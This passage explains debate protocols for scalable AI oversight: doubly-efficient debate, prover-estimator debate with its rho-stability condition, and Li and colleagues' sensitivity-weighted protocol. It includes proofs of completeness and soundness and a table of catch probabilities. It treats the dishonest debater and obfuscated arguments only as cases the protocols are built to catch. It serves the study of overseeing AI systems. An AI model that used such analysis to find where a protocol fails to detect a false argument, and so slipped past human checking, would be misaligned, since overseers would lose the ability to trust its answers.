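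*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer. If an AI system drafts a long contract, for example, a human would need to read only a few sentences. But the system must be able to write out its reasoning in enough detail that a careful human could in principle check all of it. With the 81-leaf tree, Alice could no longer develop only the branch that Bob contests. Li and colleagues point out that one question to the human can be enough, but that the running time still grows with the size of the full tree.

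### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the single path but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. He estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
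3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the claim and compares this with his earlier estimate. Alice gains from an inconsistency if she named the right direction, and loses if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's estimate for it.
6. At the bottom level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

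Unlike in the earlier game, Alice chooses the path. Bob's choice no longer evaluates the AND, because the aggregator calculates it from his probabilities.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with a hundred subclaims, and neither debater can tell which one is false. Bob can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a probability of 99%, but the claim they support has a probability of 0. Alice can win only by finding a subclaim where Bob's estimate is badly wrong. Any subclaim she chooses is almost certainly true, in which case his estimate is off by one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

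Bob can also give the same answer when all hundred subclaims are true. An honest Alice knows that he is wrong about the claim, but he is again only one percentage point off on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is *ρ-stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

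For a true claim that needs all of its subclaims, ρ is the number of subclaims, so ρ is 100 here and 3 for C in the bridge example. For S3, ρ is 1, because S3 fails only if there is an error about the weigh station. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be flawed before the majority changed, so ρ is 4.

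The potential reward grows by a factor of ρ at each level, so a Bob who lies early and tells the truth later loses more than he gained. For a tree with d levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results:

- *Completeness*: If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob.
- *Soundness*: For any strategy that Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the probability that her answer is correct, plus a small error.

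Bob needs more computation than Alice, even though he does not have to solve the hard subclaims. The bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 512 when q is 3 and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when q is 100. Each step can therefore have only a few subclaims.

Soundness does not depend on stability, so an unstable argument for a false claim still fails. But the protocol also rejects honest arguments that are unstable, such as a long proof in which every step matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check mathematical subclaims formally, leaving debate for claims that depend on a body of uncertain evidence.

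The soundness result holds on average over many questions, so it allows errors on individual ones. The related result about training assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a nearly optimal reply. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability by conditional probabilities instead of each subclaim's separate probability of error.

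### How much a verdict depends on single subclaims

Li and colleagues' protocol covers the same class of problems without asking Bob for probabilities. Alice labels each of her subclaims true or false. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, she loses. If he doesn't object, he chooses a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one. A human judges the claim at the bottom of the tree.

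Bob can choose some subclaims with higher probability than others. He gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the verdict has a total weight of at least 1, while keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible. That sum is called the *fractional block sensitivity*, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the step is stable. Bob divides each weight by the sum to get his probabilities. If Alice's claim is false, the subclaims she got wrong must be a set that reverses the verdict, so he chooses one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

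For C in the bridge example, S1, S2 and S3 each get a weight of 1, so Bob contests each with probability 1/3. Suppose the engineers have withdrawn the claim about the survey marker. Even if Bob doesn't know which subclaim is weak, he will contest the one about the piers in a third of the debates, and win those debates.

Arguments with some redundancy are easier to check. If a claim needs k true subclaims and Alice says that m are true, at least m − k + 1 of those m would have to be false to defeat the claim, so ρ = m/(m − k + 1). The table applies this to a tree with three subclaims per claim and four levels.

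| What each claim needs | Subclaims that Alice says are true | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates that guarantee a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 3 | 3 | 1 in 81 | 242 |
| at least two | 2 | 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
| at least two | 3 | 1.5 | about 1 in 5 | 14 |
| at least one | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | certain | 1 |

When every subclaim is required, Bob does no better than if he picked one of the 81 bottom claims at random. Grouping the requirements differently doesn't help. A hundred requirements split into ten groups of ten give a ρ of 10 at each of two levels, and the product is 100, the same as without grouping.

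Li and colleagues proved that an honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and her argument stays within the agreed limit on ρ. If her answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. These guarantees hold for every individual question, and neither debater has to adapt to the other's strategy.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. For the tree in which everything is required, Bob and the judge together would need answers about at least 65 of the 81 bottom claims in order to be right 90% of the time. The proof assumes that the bottom questions are all different and that Bob has no independent knowledge of which answers are suspect. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit such knowledge.

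Prover-estimator debate is a scored method because its result depends on Bob's probabilities, but the sensitivity ρ depends only on the acceptance condition and the labels of the subclaims. A modeller who uses only the labels "in" and "out" can therefore calculate ρ for each accepted claim in a graph and see which verdicts a single undetected error could overturn.
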